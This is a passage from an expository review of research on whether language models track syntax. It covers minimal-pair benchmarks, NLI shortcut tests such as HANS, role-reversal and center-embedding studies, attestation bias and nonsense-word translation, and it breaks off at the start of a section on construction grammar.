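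Agreement is common in text, so a rarer construction makes a harder test. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" and "ever" that mostly need a negation or a question. For example, "she does not drink milk anymore" is grammatical, but "she drinks milk anymore" is not. The benchmark has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. The table gives the percentage of pairs that two of the strongest models in these studies passed.

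| Test | Llama 3, 70B | Gemma 3, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, English (2025) | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Agreement, average of 101 languages (2025) | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| Agreement, languages with the least online text (2025) | 81.1 | 78.3 |
| Polarity items, English (2026) | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Polarity items, average of 33 languages (2026) | 94.6 | 97.9 |

The polarity test used Llama 3.1, a later version. Both studies used models whose probabilities researchers can compute themselves, and neither included the strongest commercial systems. The English scores leave little room for improvement, and the weaker scores in other languages seem to come from a lack of training text. Small monolingual models averaged 93.8 percent on agreement in the languages they covered, slightly more than Llama or Gemma. However, Jumelet and colleagues found that an attractor, a noun of the wrong number between subject and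 verb, still reduced the models' preference for the correct form.

Some English constructions are harder. In a 2026 study that included the full range of BLiMP's contrasts and deliberately implausible sentences, pair accuracy was roughly 80 percent for both GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B.

### What word sequences can solve

A model could judge some of these pairs correctly by remembering which short sequences of words are common. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that a simple n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, does fairly well on parts of BLiMP. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the benchmark's templates for producing sentences that vary little in structure and have implausible meanings.

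A five-gram model predicts each word from the previous four. It could learn to prefer "are" after "keys to the cabinet" if that phrase was common enough in its training text. In a longer phrase such as "the keys to the old wooden cabinet", "keys" falls outside those four words. Another method is to use nonsense sentences, which contain unfamiliar word sequences. Some researchers go further and remove a whole construction from the training text.

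Another control is to run an n-gram model on the same pairs and look at the ones it gets wrong. Güven and colleagues did this with a five-gram model, which scored 63.2 percent on average. The 12 multilingual models they tested averaged 94.5 percent on the pairs the five-gram model got right and 87.7 percent on those it got wrong. The gap was 13.1 percentage points for the smallest Gemma model but only 2.8 for the largest.

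Larger models therefore depend less on whatever makes a pair easy for a five-gram model. The largest Gemma scored 96.1 percent on the pairs the five-gram model failed. A system that used only the five-gram model's statistics would score zero on those pairs, so local word sequences cannot explain Gemma's result. The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because those pairs may be difficult for other reasons, such as a longer distance between the negation and the polarity item.

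A model that beats the five-gram model may still rely on lexical cues. Güven and colleagues made most of their ungrammatical sentences by removing a negation or replacing it with a positive word. A model could pass those pairs with the rule that "anymore" needs a negative word somewhere in the sentence, but that rule would wrongly accept "the man who does not smoke drinks milk anymore", where the negation is inside the relative clause. Some of their English pairs are better tests because both sentences contain the same words in a different order, such as "have you sent this to Congress yet" and "you have sent this to Congress yet". Agreement with an attractor is also a stricter test, since the sentence has both a singular and a plural noun and only its structure determines which one the verb agrees with.

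### Asking a model for its judgement

People in grammar experiments normally judge one sentence at a time. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, gave models a similar task. For each of 80 sentences, they asked ten times, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and the ChatGPT of early 2023.

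The models were right 57.2 percent of the time and answered yes 74.7 percent of the time. Davinci3 accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences but also most of the ungrammatical ones. The models often changed their answer when asked the same question again. The 80 human participants were more consistent than the models and more accurate on ungrammatical sentences, and they improved with repetition.

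The inconsistency arises partly because these systems, at ordinary settings, sample each answer at random according to its probability. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.87 every time would still switch between successive answers in 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 23 percent of cases, which is about the rate Dentella and colleagues observed. Random sampling does not explain the bias towards "yes", however.

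Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) returned to the same 80 sentences in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They wrote a match for each sentence to form a minimal pair, then compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 gave the two sentences. Both models scored at or near 100 percent on everything except center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "the trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired won was stolen". People scored 47.1 percent on those sentences. Across individual items, the more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people accepted it, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude.

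Hu and colleagues also questioned the original study's grammaticality labels. About 43 percent of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the study counted as ungrammatical. The study had also let the models answer freely but required people to press one of two keys. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, the bias toward answering yes disappeared for every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the human participants. The test sentences were already public by then, so the training data for these newer models may have included them.

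### Two standards or two measurements

In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team objected that this comparison held models to an easier standard than people, who can judge a sentence without seeing a better version of it. If probability reveals grammaticality, a cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but even the best cutoff sorted only about 60 percent correctly.

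Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that no such cutoff should exist, even for a model that has learned the grammar. In their account, a writer first chooses a message, with probability P(m), and then puts it into words. Each error has a small probability ε, and there are K different errors to make. If the strings are not also likely slips for other messages, then approximately

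P(correct sentence) = (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(sentence with one particular error) = (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m).

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, the correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one, however common the message is. But if the two sentences express different messages, P(m) no longer cancels, and a message more than 1,000 times as likely can outweigh the error. In the paper's example, "he went to the store herself" may well be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write about an unnamed man far more often than about someone called Cordelia.

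The researchers tested this account on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. In English, they also pooled the sentences and measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one. The rate never exceeded 75 percent for GPT-2 or Llama 3 70B, even after corrections for length and word frequency. This answers the demand for a cutoff, but it does not show that a model which passes a pair must have learned grammar, because a five-gram model can also pass some pairs. Drawing that conclusion still requires controls against shortcuts.

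The two methods measure different abilities. Comparing probabilities measures whether a grammatical difference affects the model's predictions. A direct question also requires the model to understand the phrase "grammatically correct" and to report its judgement in words. Failing the direct question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks grammar, though it does show that the model cannot reliably judge grammaticality when asked.

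Further training can affect the two abilities differently. Jumelet and colleagues found that training models for conversation lowered their accuracy on sentence pairs by about 3 percentage points on average, even though such training teaches them to answer questions. They also cite a 2025 study in which asking larger models about grammaticality worked better than comparing the probabilities they assigned to sentences. The 2023 finding of near-chance judgements is therefore weak evidence about current systems.

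### Correct form and correct meaning

Neither method tests whether a model correctly identifies who did what to whom. "The dog chewed the bone" and "the bone chewed the dog" are both grammatical, so a grammaticality test does not rank one above the other. A model that gets the agreement right in "the bones chew the dog" may still treat the dog as the agent.

Some researchers therefore test form and meaning separately. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses one set of pairs for grammar and another for concepts in each language it covers. In a pair that tests thematic roles, both sentences must be grammatical but differ in meaning. A minimal pair that tests grammar keeps the meaning the same so that only the grammar can affect the score.

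## Sentences where the words and the structure disagree

Researchers often test how a model interprets a sentence by asking whether it implies a second sentence. "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "the actor paid the judge", even though the second sentence contains no new words. A model that relies only on the words is likely to classify this as an implication.

### Three rules that usually work

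In this task, called natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it or does neither. MNLI, a widely used training set, has about 393,000 pairs from crowdworkers. By 2019, models trained on MNLI scored close to humans on its test questions.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that these models had learned shortcuts. They described three, each of which wrongly accepts some hypotheses:

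| Shortcut | What the premise supposedly entails | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

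Only the overlap rule ignores word order completely. To apply the constituent rule, a model has to detect where a clause begins and ends, so it can track some syntax and still make this mistake.

MNLI's training data encourages all three rules. It contains 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule gives the right answer for 89 percent of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis drops a negation.

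McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around cases where the shortcuts fail. A program filled each of 30 templates 1,000 times to make 30,000 pairs, 10,000 for each shortcut. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so a model that follows the overlap rule always answers "entailed". It scores 100 percent on the entailed half and 0 percent on the other. Its overall score is 50 percent, as with random guessing, so each half should be scored separately.

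The researchers also chose words that make the events in both sentences plausible, so knowledge of likely events doesn't help a model. They avoided pairs like "the student read the book" and "the book read the student", which a model could judge by knowing that books don't read. The misleading cue in HANS is the repetition of words.

BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI after training on it. On HANS, it got at least 95 percent of the entailed pairs right for each shortcut, but on the non-entailed half it scored 16 percent for lexical overlap, 4 percent for subsequence and 16 percent for constituent. It was wrong every time the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, as in "the judge called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the judge".

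These errors don't prove that BERT lacked the syntax. Another researcher had found that the same version of BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. Denning and colleagues compare such cases to a person who fails to paint a copy of a picture but may still have seen it perfectly well. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored 100 percent on every part of the test.

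Some of that improvement came from learning the templates. If the added passive premises always entailed their hypotheses, BERT accepted every passive pair that it should have rejected, and if they never did, it rejected every passive pair that it should have accepted. But it also transferred what it had learned to some other constructions, such as relative clauses.

People also made mistakes on HANS. Ninety-five crowdworkers averaged 76 percent accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97 percent. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on both halves of the dataset, so the shortcuts are unlikely to explain their errors.

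BERT still fails HANS after standard training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an overall score of 52.4 percent, and less than 10 percent on each group of non-entailed pairs. One of the more successful corrective training methods tested in the paper raised the overall score to 65.0 percent.

### Larger models and other prompts

Larger models can attempt HANS without training on MNLI, because an experimenter can put the question in a prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored only 51.6 percent when given the question alone, but 73.2 percent when the prompt also included several worked examples.

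*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting methods on eight models. For six of them, the table gives the percentage of non-entailed pairs they got right, averaged over the three shortcuts.

| Model | Question only | Three examples first | Written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 37.3 | 56.0 | 40.7 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 16.3 | 24.3 | 57.7 |
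| Llama 2, 70B | 43.1 | 2.8 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.8 | 23.8 | 57.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 64.5 | 53.4 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 85.1 |

The examples came from MNLI, where overlapping words usually signal entailment. That may be why they made Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo rely so much more on word overlap.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes models rely less on shortcuts, but it did not make Llama 2 13B better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. The model had been answering "entailed" almost every time, and written reasoning made it give that answer less often. Its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98 to 55 percent, while its overall score stayed at about 57 percent. Sometimes the reasoning restates the shortcut. Gemini Pro wrote that "the professor recommended the bankers" was syntactically identical to its premise, "the manager near the professor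 recommended the bankers".

The researchers also conclude that larger models use shortcuts more, but their results are mixed. Llama 2 70B did worse than the 7B version when the prompt included examples and better when it contained only the question. GPT-4 did best with all three prompts.

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit from model size. It tested base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on HANS and other inference benchmarks. The models did poorly on HANS without examples, but even one example helped considerably, and larger models did better. The examples came from the benchmarks' own data, so those for HANS could include pairs on which the shortcuts fail.

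More recent scores also vary widely. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports 82 percent for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when given only the question. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3 percent, and 54.9 percent after the researchers amplified some of its attention heads. So a recent small model can still score close to chance, while GPT-4o scored well above chance but below the linguists' 97 percent.

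Min and colleagues also found that a higher HANS score does not always mean better understanding. They added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, using Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what. GPT-4o's score rose to 87 percent on HANS but fell from 91 to 75 percent on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model answered "not entailed" more often. That answer is often right on HANS, where the sentences look misleadingly alike, but it is wrong when a paraphrase does follow from the original sentence.

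Small models show the same lopsided pattern in other tests. *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) tested inferences about tense and aspect. In Chinese, an 8-billion-parameter Llama got 92.6 percent of the entailed pairs right but 13.5 percent of the pairs without entailment. Its overall score in Chinese was 37.3 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Claude 3.5 did best.

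### Paraphrases and missing words

PAWS, a 2019 dataset, applies a similar test to paraphrases. The task is to classify whether two sentences mean the same thing. *SkillPoison* (2026), which uses the dataset, describes it as a challenge for models that rely too much on lexical overlap. A model that counts shared words would wrongly choose "the panther punched the tiger" over "the panther was punched by the tiger" as a paraphrase of "the tiger punched the panther".

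Removing the nouns or verbs from an inference benchmark shows how much of it a model can solve without knowing who did what. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests three large models this way and measures the share of above-chance accuracy that remains. On MNLI, where chance is 33 percent, a model whose accuracy fell from 81 to 57 percent would keep half of its above-chance accuracy.

| Model | MNLI without nouns | MNLI without verbs | ANLI without nouns |
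|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 71 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 64 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 50 | 23 |

ANLI is a harder benchmark, with items that people wrote to fool models. Without nouns, a model usually can't identify the participants, so the accuracy it keeps on MNLI must come from something else, such as a negation or a familiar phrase. As in the earlier experiments with shuffled words, a model that keeps some accuracy when the structure is damaged may still use structure when the sentence is complete.

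### Swapping the participants

Swapping the participants in a HANS sentence leaves the event plausible, but in other sentences it can make a likely event unlikely. Allyson Ettinger tested BERT on such role reversals in 2020. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) cites her work among several studies in which models' knowledge of the world depended heavily on how a problem was worded.

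Kauf and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to each sentence in pairs such as "the teacher bought the laptop" and "the laptop bought the teacher". A model passed if it gave the plausible sentence a higher probability. They tested five base models, which were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-J and a 30-billion-parameter version of MPT from 2023.

| Implausible version | Change | Models' accuracy | People's accuracy |
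|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop bought the teacher | roles swapped, one animate noun | 93–98% | 100% |
| The boy tutored the nanny | roles swapped, two animate nouns | 74–84% | 95% |
| The criminal is arresting the cop | roles swapped, two animate nouns | 79–89% | 100% |
| The actor won the battle | "battle" replaces "award" | 86–93% | 99% |

The first human score is partly a product of the design, because the researchers kept only participants who rated the plausible sentences of that type clearly higher than the implausible ones. People still did much better than the models on sentences with two animate nouns, which the researchers did not use to select participants.

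Sentences with two animate participants are harder to judge because one general rule is not enough. A model can reject "the laptop bought the teacher" if it has learned that buyers are usually people or organisations. But a nanny and a boy can both tutor someone, so the model must have learned which of them usually does. Four simpler systems based on word statistics scored between 66 and 90 percent on pairs with one animate noun, but only one of them scored above chance on pairs with two, at 62 percent.

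Animacy doesn't fully explain the results. The models did worse on the actor pairs than on the laptop pairs, even though actors are animate and awards and battles are not. Kauf and colleagues conclude that models separate possible events from impossible ones better than they separate likely events from unlikely ones. Larger models did better on pairs with two animate nouns, but even MPT did much worse than people.

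The models were about equally accurate on passives. In "the laptop was bought by the teacher", the agent comes last, so a rule that treats the first noun as the agent would wrongly label this the implausible sentence. The models' accuracy is therefore fairly good evidence that they took account of the passive form.

Kauf and colleagues also compared each active sentence's score with its passive version's and found correlations between 0.79 and 0.93. That is weaker evidence, because the two sentences share their content words. BERT's scores for sentences with two animate nouns correlated at 0.95 with its scores for the role-reversed versions, even though reversing the roles changes the meaning. When synonyms replaced the original words, the models' correlations fell to between 0.27 and 0.56, while people's ratings still correlated at 0.90. The probabilities depended heavily on the particular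 words, even though the models usually ranked the two sentences of a pair correctly.

A model can give "the laptop bought the teacher" a low probability without understanding it. The model may have parsed the laptop as the buyer and assigned that event a low probability, or it may only have learned that "bought" rarely follows "laptop". To find out how a model interprets an implausible sentence, an experimenter has to ask the model about it.

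### Implausible sentences within sentences

In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked such questions about center-embedded sentences, such as "the bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". The verbs come in the reverse order of the nouns, so the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle and the bicycle fell over. The test, CenterBench, has 360 sentences with one to six levels of embedding and 9,720 questions about them.

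Half of the sentences describe plausible events. In the other half, a program gave each noun a verb that suits a different noun, as in "the horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". According to the syntax, the elephant neighed and the horse trumpeted, but a model that relies on word associations will answer that the horse neighed.

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, first without extended reasoning. Accuracy fell from about 80 percent with one level of embedding to between 24 and 52 percent with six. With one or two levels, plausibility had little measurable effect. From the third level on, the models did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, and the gap grew to more than 9 percentage points by the sixth. So word associations became more important as the structure became harder to follow.

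That average combines different kinds of question. Claude's median gap, taken over every combination of depth and question type, was 26.8 points. On questions about the results of an action, however, plausibility made the models less accurate. In the researchers' example, "the dog that the mailman startled barked", the expected answer is that the mailman made the dog bark. The sentence states only that the mailman startled the dog and that the dog barked, so these questions also test whether a model infers a cause.

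The test's plausible sentences also use ordinary verbs such as "saw" and "caught", while its implausible ones use unusual phrases such as "trumpeted at". Some of the gap may therefore come from unfamiliar wording rather than from a conflict with the syntax. HANS and the role-reversal pairs avoid this problem by keeping the content words the same.

Extended reasoning improved accuracy. The researchers tested it in Claude and Gemini, and compared DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. The written reasoning still contained several kinds of error, including giving the plausible relationship instead of the stated one and refusing to report an implausible relationship. These scores are for models from around the start of 2025, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

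### Conclusions a model already believes

Familiarity can also mislead a model about whether one statement supports another. Suppose the premise is "the mayor of Paris visited Lyon" and the hypothesis is "Paris is in France". The hypothesis is true, but it doesn't follow from the premise. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna et al., 2023) calls the tendency to answer "entailed" in such cases attestation bias.

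They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, then whether the premise entailed it. They compared how often the model answered "entailed" for hypotheses it had labeled true and for the others. This comparison alone could mislead, since statements that do follow from a premise may also tend to be well-known facts. So they ran a second test that paired each hypothesis with a random premise, which made "entailed" the wrong answer. The models of the time still gave that answer more often for hypotheses they had labeled true.

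Older inference systems had a similar bias with a different source. A system that sees only the hypothesis can score far above chance on some benchmarks, because the way people wrote the items left clues to the answers. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this older bias comes from the task's training data, while attestation bias comes from the facts a model learns in pretraining. The paper has a model generate alternative versions of the question and uses the answers as extra evidence. If "X bought Y" entails "X owns Y", the entailment should hold whichever companies X and Y are.

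Syllogisms can test newer models on the same conflict. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares models' answers with the logical validity of each argument and the believability of its conclusion. On average, 81.7 percent of answers matched validity and 56.2 percent matched believability. Six models scored above 95 percent on validity.

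Each answer is scored against both the argument's validity and the believability of its conclusion, so a model that always follows the logic must miss on believability whenever the two disagree. GPT-OSS-20B matched validity 99.5 percent of the time and believability 51.6 percent, as expected of a model that follows the logic, but the paper describes the second figure as a weakness in judging plausibility. Two small models matched believability more often than validity, Llama 3.2 3B by 14.5 percentage points and the 1B version by 8.5. These arguments test logic as much as syntax, but they show that by 2025 some models could almost always judge validity regardless of whether the conclusion was believable.

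### Misreading a sentence or correcting it

People sometimes read a sentence as meaning something plausible that differs from its literal meaning. The best-known example is "no head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take it to mean that we should not ignore head injuries, however trivial. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) explains that the literal meaning is the opposite. "No crime is too small to be punished" has the same form and means that we can punish every crime, however small, so the head injury sentence means that we can ignore every head injury, however trivial.

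The 2023 study used 32 sentences of this kind to test language models. It compared the surprisal of the last word with its surprisal in two similar sentences:

| Sentence | Literal meaning |
|---|---|
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | implausible |
| Some head injury is too severe to be ignored | plausible |
| Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored | implausible |

If a model follows the literal meaning, "ignored" should be about as surprising in the first sentence as in the third, but if it reads the first sentence as most people do, "ignored" should be less surprising in the first than in the third. The paper's subtitle, *Easier with Syntax, Harder with Semantics*, summarizes its finding that illusions involving syntax tricked models more easily than those involving meaning. The sentence about head injuries is so well known that a current model may have been trained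 on an explanation of it. A correct answer would therefore be weak evidence, and an experimenter would need new sentences of the same form.

A reader who chooses the usual interpretation may have missed the grammar or may be correcting a supposed mistake, and the correction can be reasonable. Suppose that for every sentence meant to describe a bone chewing a dog, writers produce a million meant to describe a dog chewing a bone, and that they accidentally swap the nouns in one of every 10,000 sentences. "The bone chewed the dog" will then appear about 100 times by mistake for each time it appears on purpose, so a reader who assumes a mistake will be right about 99 percent of the time.

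The same assumption would be a bad one in a story about an enchanted bone. If a bone chews a dog once for every ten times a dog chews a bone, sentences that mistakenly say the bone chewed the dog are about a thousand times rarer than sentences that say it on purpose. A reader who corrects likely mistakes should therefore accept the literal meaning once the context supports it. The story won't enable a reader to follow syntax they couldn't follow before, though it may make the right answer easier to guess. Asking what the sentence literally says also helps tell these readers apart, because someone who has understood and corrected the sentence can still report its original wording.

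Reversible sentences separate the two explanations more directly because they stay plausible when the subject and object are swapped. A reader has no reason to suspect a mistake in "The judge called the lawyer," so BERT's score of 0 percent on swapped subjects and objects in HANS can't be explained as sensible error correction. BERT either failed to track who did what to whom or failed to use that information in its answer.

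The CenterBench results are harder to classify. The models showed little preference for plausible events when sentences had one or two levels of embedding, so they were not correcting every strange sentence. The preference appeared as the syntax got harder, which suggests that the models lost track of the structure and fell back on plausibility. That fallback may be reasonable, because a reader who is unsure of the structure should give more weight to what usually happens. When a reasoning model refuses to report that an elephant neighed, however, it has probably worked out the sentence's meaning and rejected it.

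## Nonsense words and unusual constructions

Conflict items use ordinary words in a sentence whose syntax conflicts with the cues those words give. Two other designs change what the words contribute. One replaces the content words with nonsense strings, leaving a model little to use except grammar. The other puts a familiar word in a construction that gives it an unusual meaning, such as "sneeze" in "he sneezed the napkin off the table".

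The nonsense design dates back to at least 1903, when Andrew Ingraham, a Massachusetts schoolmaster, pointed out how much a reader can infer from "the gostak distims the doshes". The reader can tell that doshes are countable and that a gostak can distim them. The syntax also identifies the gostak as the agent and the doshes as the patient, although no word in the sentence hints at who is likely to do what.

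### Translating nonsense

In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) used a program to alter whole passages, replacing the stem of each content word with a random made-up one and keeping the ending. "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". The program left function words, punctuation, capital letters and numerals unchanged, and it used the same made-up stem for a given word throughout a passage.

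The main experiment used 150 passages, 50 each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. GPT-5.1, a reasoning model, had to translate each one into normal English, using specific words rather than placeholders such as "something". The table shows part of one translation, from an unpublished student essay about a film.

| Original | Nonsense version | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the film | At the ghybe of the swuint | At the start of the story |
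| we are introduced to Chow Mo-wan | we are haiveed to Wourge Phrear-gwurr | we meet a man, Chow |
| who moves into an apartment downtown | who sproles into an ghitch flount | who moves into an apartment building |
| with his spouse | with his crurp | with his wife |

The researchers scored each translation by using an embedding model to convert it and its original into vectors, then measuring how similar the vectors were. Identical texts score 1. The mean score was .59, and scores ranged from .34 to .99. A vague translation might resemble any text of the same genre, so the researchers also compared each translation with a different original from its genre. That baseline averaged .43, so the translations captured something specific to their own passages.

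The passage that scored .99 was an excerpt from *Great Expectations*, which the model had certainly seen in training. To test how much such familiarity matters, Lupyan and Yang compared nine pairs of passages matched by topic. One passage in each pair came from a source in the training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The familiar passages averaged .69 and the unpublished ones .61, a difference that was not statistically reliable. With only nine pairs, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size, which is half the gap between the main result and its baseline.

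An unpublished essay can also have a well-known subject. The model could not have inferred from suffixes or function words that the man in the example is called Chow. It had probably recognised the plot of Wong Kar-wai's film *In the Mood for Love*, whose main character is Chow Mo-wan.

### What is left when the content words are gone

The nonsense texts retain more than syntactic structure. For example, "an" before "ghitch" shows that the missing word began with a vowel sound, which fits "apartment". Lupyan and Yang tested several of the remaining cues by removing them from the same 150 passages.

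| Version | Mean similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| BLANK in place of every content-word stem | .592 |
| Standard nonsense words | .589 |
| Most punctuation removed | .560 |
| Auxiliary verbs replaced as well | .558 |
| Auxiliary verbs and prepositions replaced as well | .499 |
| Capital letters and numerals removed | .476 |

The BLANK version hides which words are repeated. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro turned "If a BLANK BLANK BLANKs with BLANK BLANK" into "If a state law conflicts with federal law", as part of a correct account of how federal law overrides state law. The average score did not fall, but the results varied more, as some passages became unrecoverable and others came out better. In the standard version, the words that occurred most often were easier to translate, so repetition is still a cue when it is available.

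Removing capitals and numerals hurt the models' performance most, more than replacing auxiliaries and prepositions did. Capitals mark names and numerals can reveal a topic, so part of the models' success comes from information that has little to do with syntax. In a sports report that Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give as an example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "88 receptions for 884 yards". The numbers suggested American football, and the model could then use what it knew about the sport to fill in a one-year contract for $12 million. But it named the wrong teams and turned a player's years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth".

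A single real word can have a similar effect. OpenAI's o3 was given a nonsense version of an online post that asked whether a kind of Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. It translated the post as a question about the seasoning MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 translated it as a question about Dutch smoked beef and got most of the other details right. The grammar had not changed, so the improvement came from one lexical cue combined with knowledge of Dutch food.

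Embedding similarity is also a coarse measure of success. In one example, an old mare grazing in a hillside pasture became a young person playing by a path. The reported similarity was still .64, above the average for the 150 passages. The model missed the words but recovered much of the sentence's grammatical structure. In both versions a female moves about and reaches for something, as if what lay beneath her were worse than what she could get elsewhere. A translation with the right words in the wrong roles might score well too, because embedding models are poor at detecting swaps of subject and object, as Rizwan and colleagues found.

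Lupyan and Yang report briefly that base models failed, that instruction-tuned models without reasoning did badly, and that only reasoning models succeeded, with Gemini 3 Pro the best. Base models might fail only because they don't treat the prompt as a request, but instruction-tuned models do, so decoding the text seems to depend on working through it at length. A reasoning model can guess the topic, try out words and check them against later sentences. Because it works out its answer in writing, its success is little evidence of how its layers interpret an ordinary sentence. Lupyan and Yang don't know whether the models identify the topic first or build it up from smaller patterns.

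People can also do some of this. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, adults read a nonsense version of a children's story once and then answered questions without looking back. The story used "stronk" in place of "cricket", and 38 percent of the readers correctly chose "an insect" as its meaning. None of the participants who answered the same questions without reading the story chose that answer.

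### What pattern matching explains

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas use these translations to argue that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, not an inferior substitute for it. The patterns are constructions, which range from single words, through phrases with a gap such as "to jog ___ memory", to templates such as subject, verb and two objects. On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could describe someone eating a toasted bagel or buying a used book. When the sentence appeared in a longer nonsense passage, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair". No single sentence in the passage is clear, but each rules out some readings of the others.

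A system that works this way cannot keep syntax, word meaning and world knowledge separate, as Lupyan and Yang also conclude. Their results count against the view that models get meaning only from content words and ignore sentence structure. But the results don't show that syntax overrides lexical cues, because a nonsense sentence doesn't suggest a familiar event that its syntax could contradict.

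A narrower test would be to ask a model who did the distimming in "the gostak distims the doshes" and in "the gostak is distimmed by the doshes". Knowledge of football or federal law would not help it answer. Researchers use nonsense sentences in this more controlled way when they probe hidden states for syntactic trees, and when they look for neurons that a model uses for both English and nonsense grammars.

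### Languages described in a prompt

Nonsense passages still follow English grammar, but the invented languages that Zimmerman and colleagues tested do not, so a model has to get their rules from the prompt. One task checked whether models merely repeat unusual material. It used two prompts that listed the same rare letter pairs. The first asked for an ordinary English story, and the second presented the pairs as parts of a new language and asked for a story in that language.

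GPT-4o's median output contained 0.2 percent rare pairs in the first case and 57 percent in the second, and OLMo's contained 0.6 and 71 percent. Exposure to the letter pairs was therefore not enough to make these models use them. The base version of Llama used very few rare pairs in either case, with no reliable difference between the two.

The translation tasks come closer to testing syntax. In one, the ending -qw marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, and the endings for the other tenses also change places, so a model that copies an ending changes the tense. A correct answer must also preserve who owns what, how people are related and each noun's grammatical role, although the words and their order are different. In the harder task, the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt.

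Qwen3-32B with extended thinking reached a median similarity of .65 to the correct answer on the harder task, and it sometimes produced an exact match across the translation tasks. GPT-4o had the next-best score, .06, so the same Qwen model without thinking scored no higher. OLMo and Llama had medians of zero. Comparing Qwen with and without thinking is cleaner than the comparison for nonsense passages because it involves a single model, and it again suggests that the written steps account for much of the success.

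### When a construction changes a word's meaning

"Sneeze" normally takes no object. A theory in which the verb determines who and what can take part in an event needs a special sense of "sneeze", roughly "to move something by sneezing", to explain "he sneezed the napkin off the table". Construction grammar, which the linguist Adele Goldberg set out in a 1995 book, avoids this by giving the sentence pattern its own meaning. The pattern means that someone causes something to move, and the verb specifies how. Linguists call the resulting shift in a word's meaning coercion.

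One verb can appear in several such patterns:

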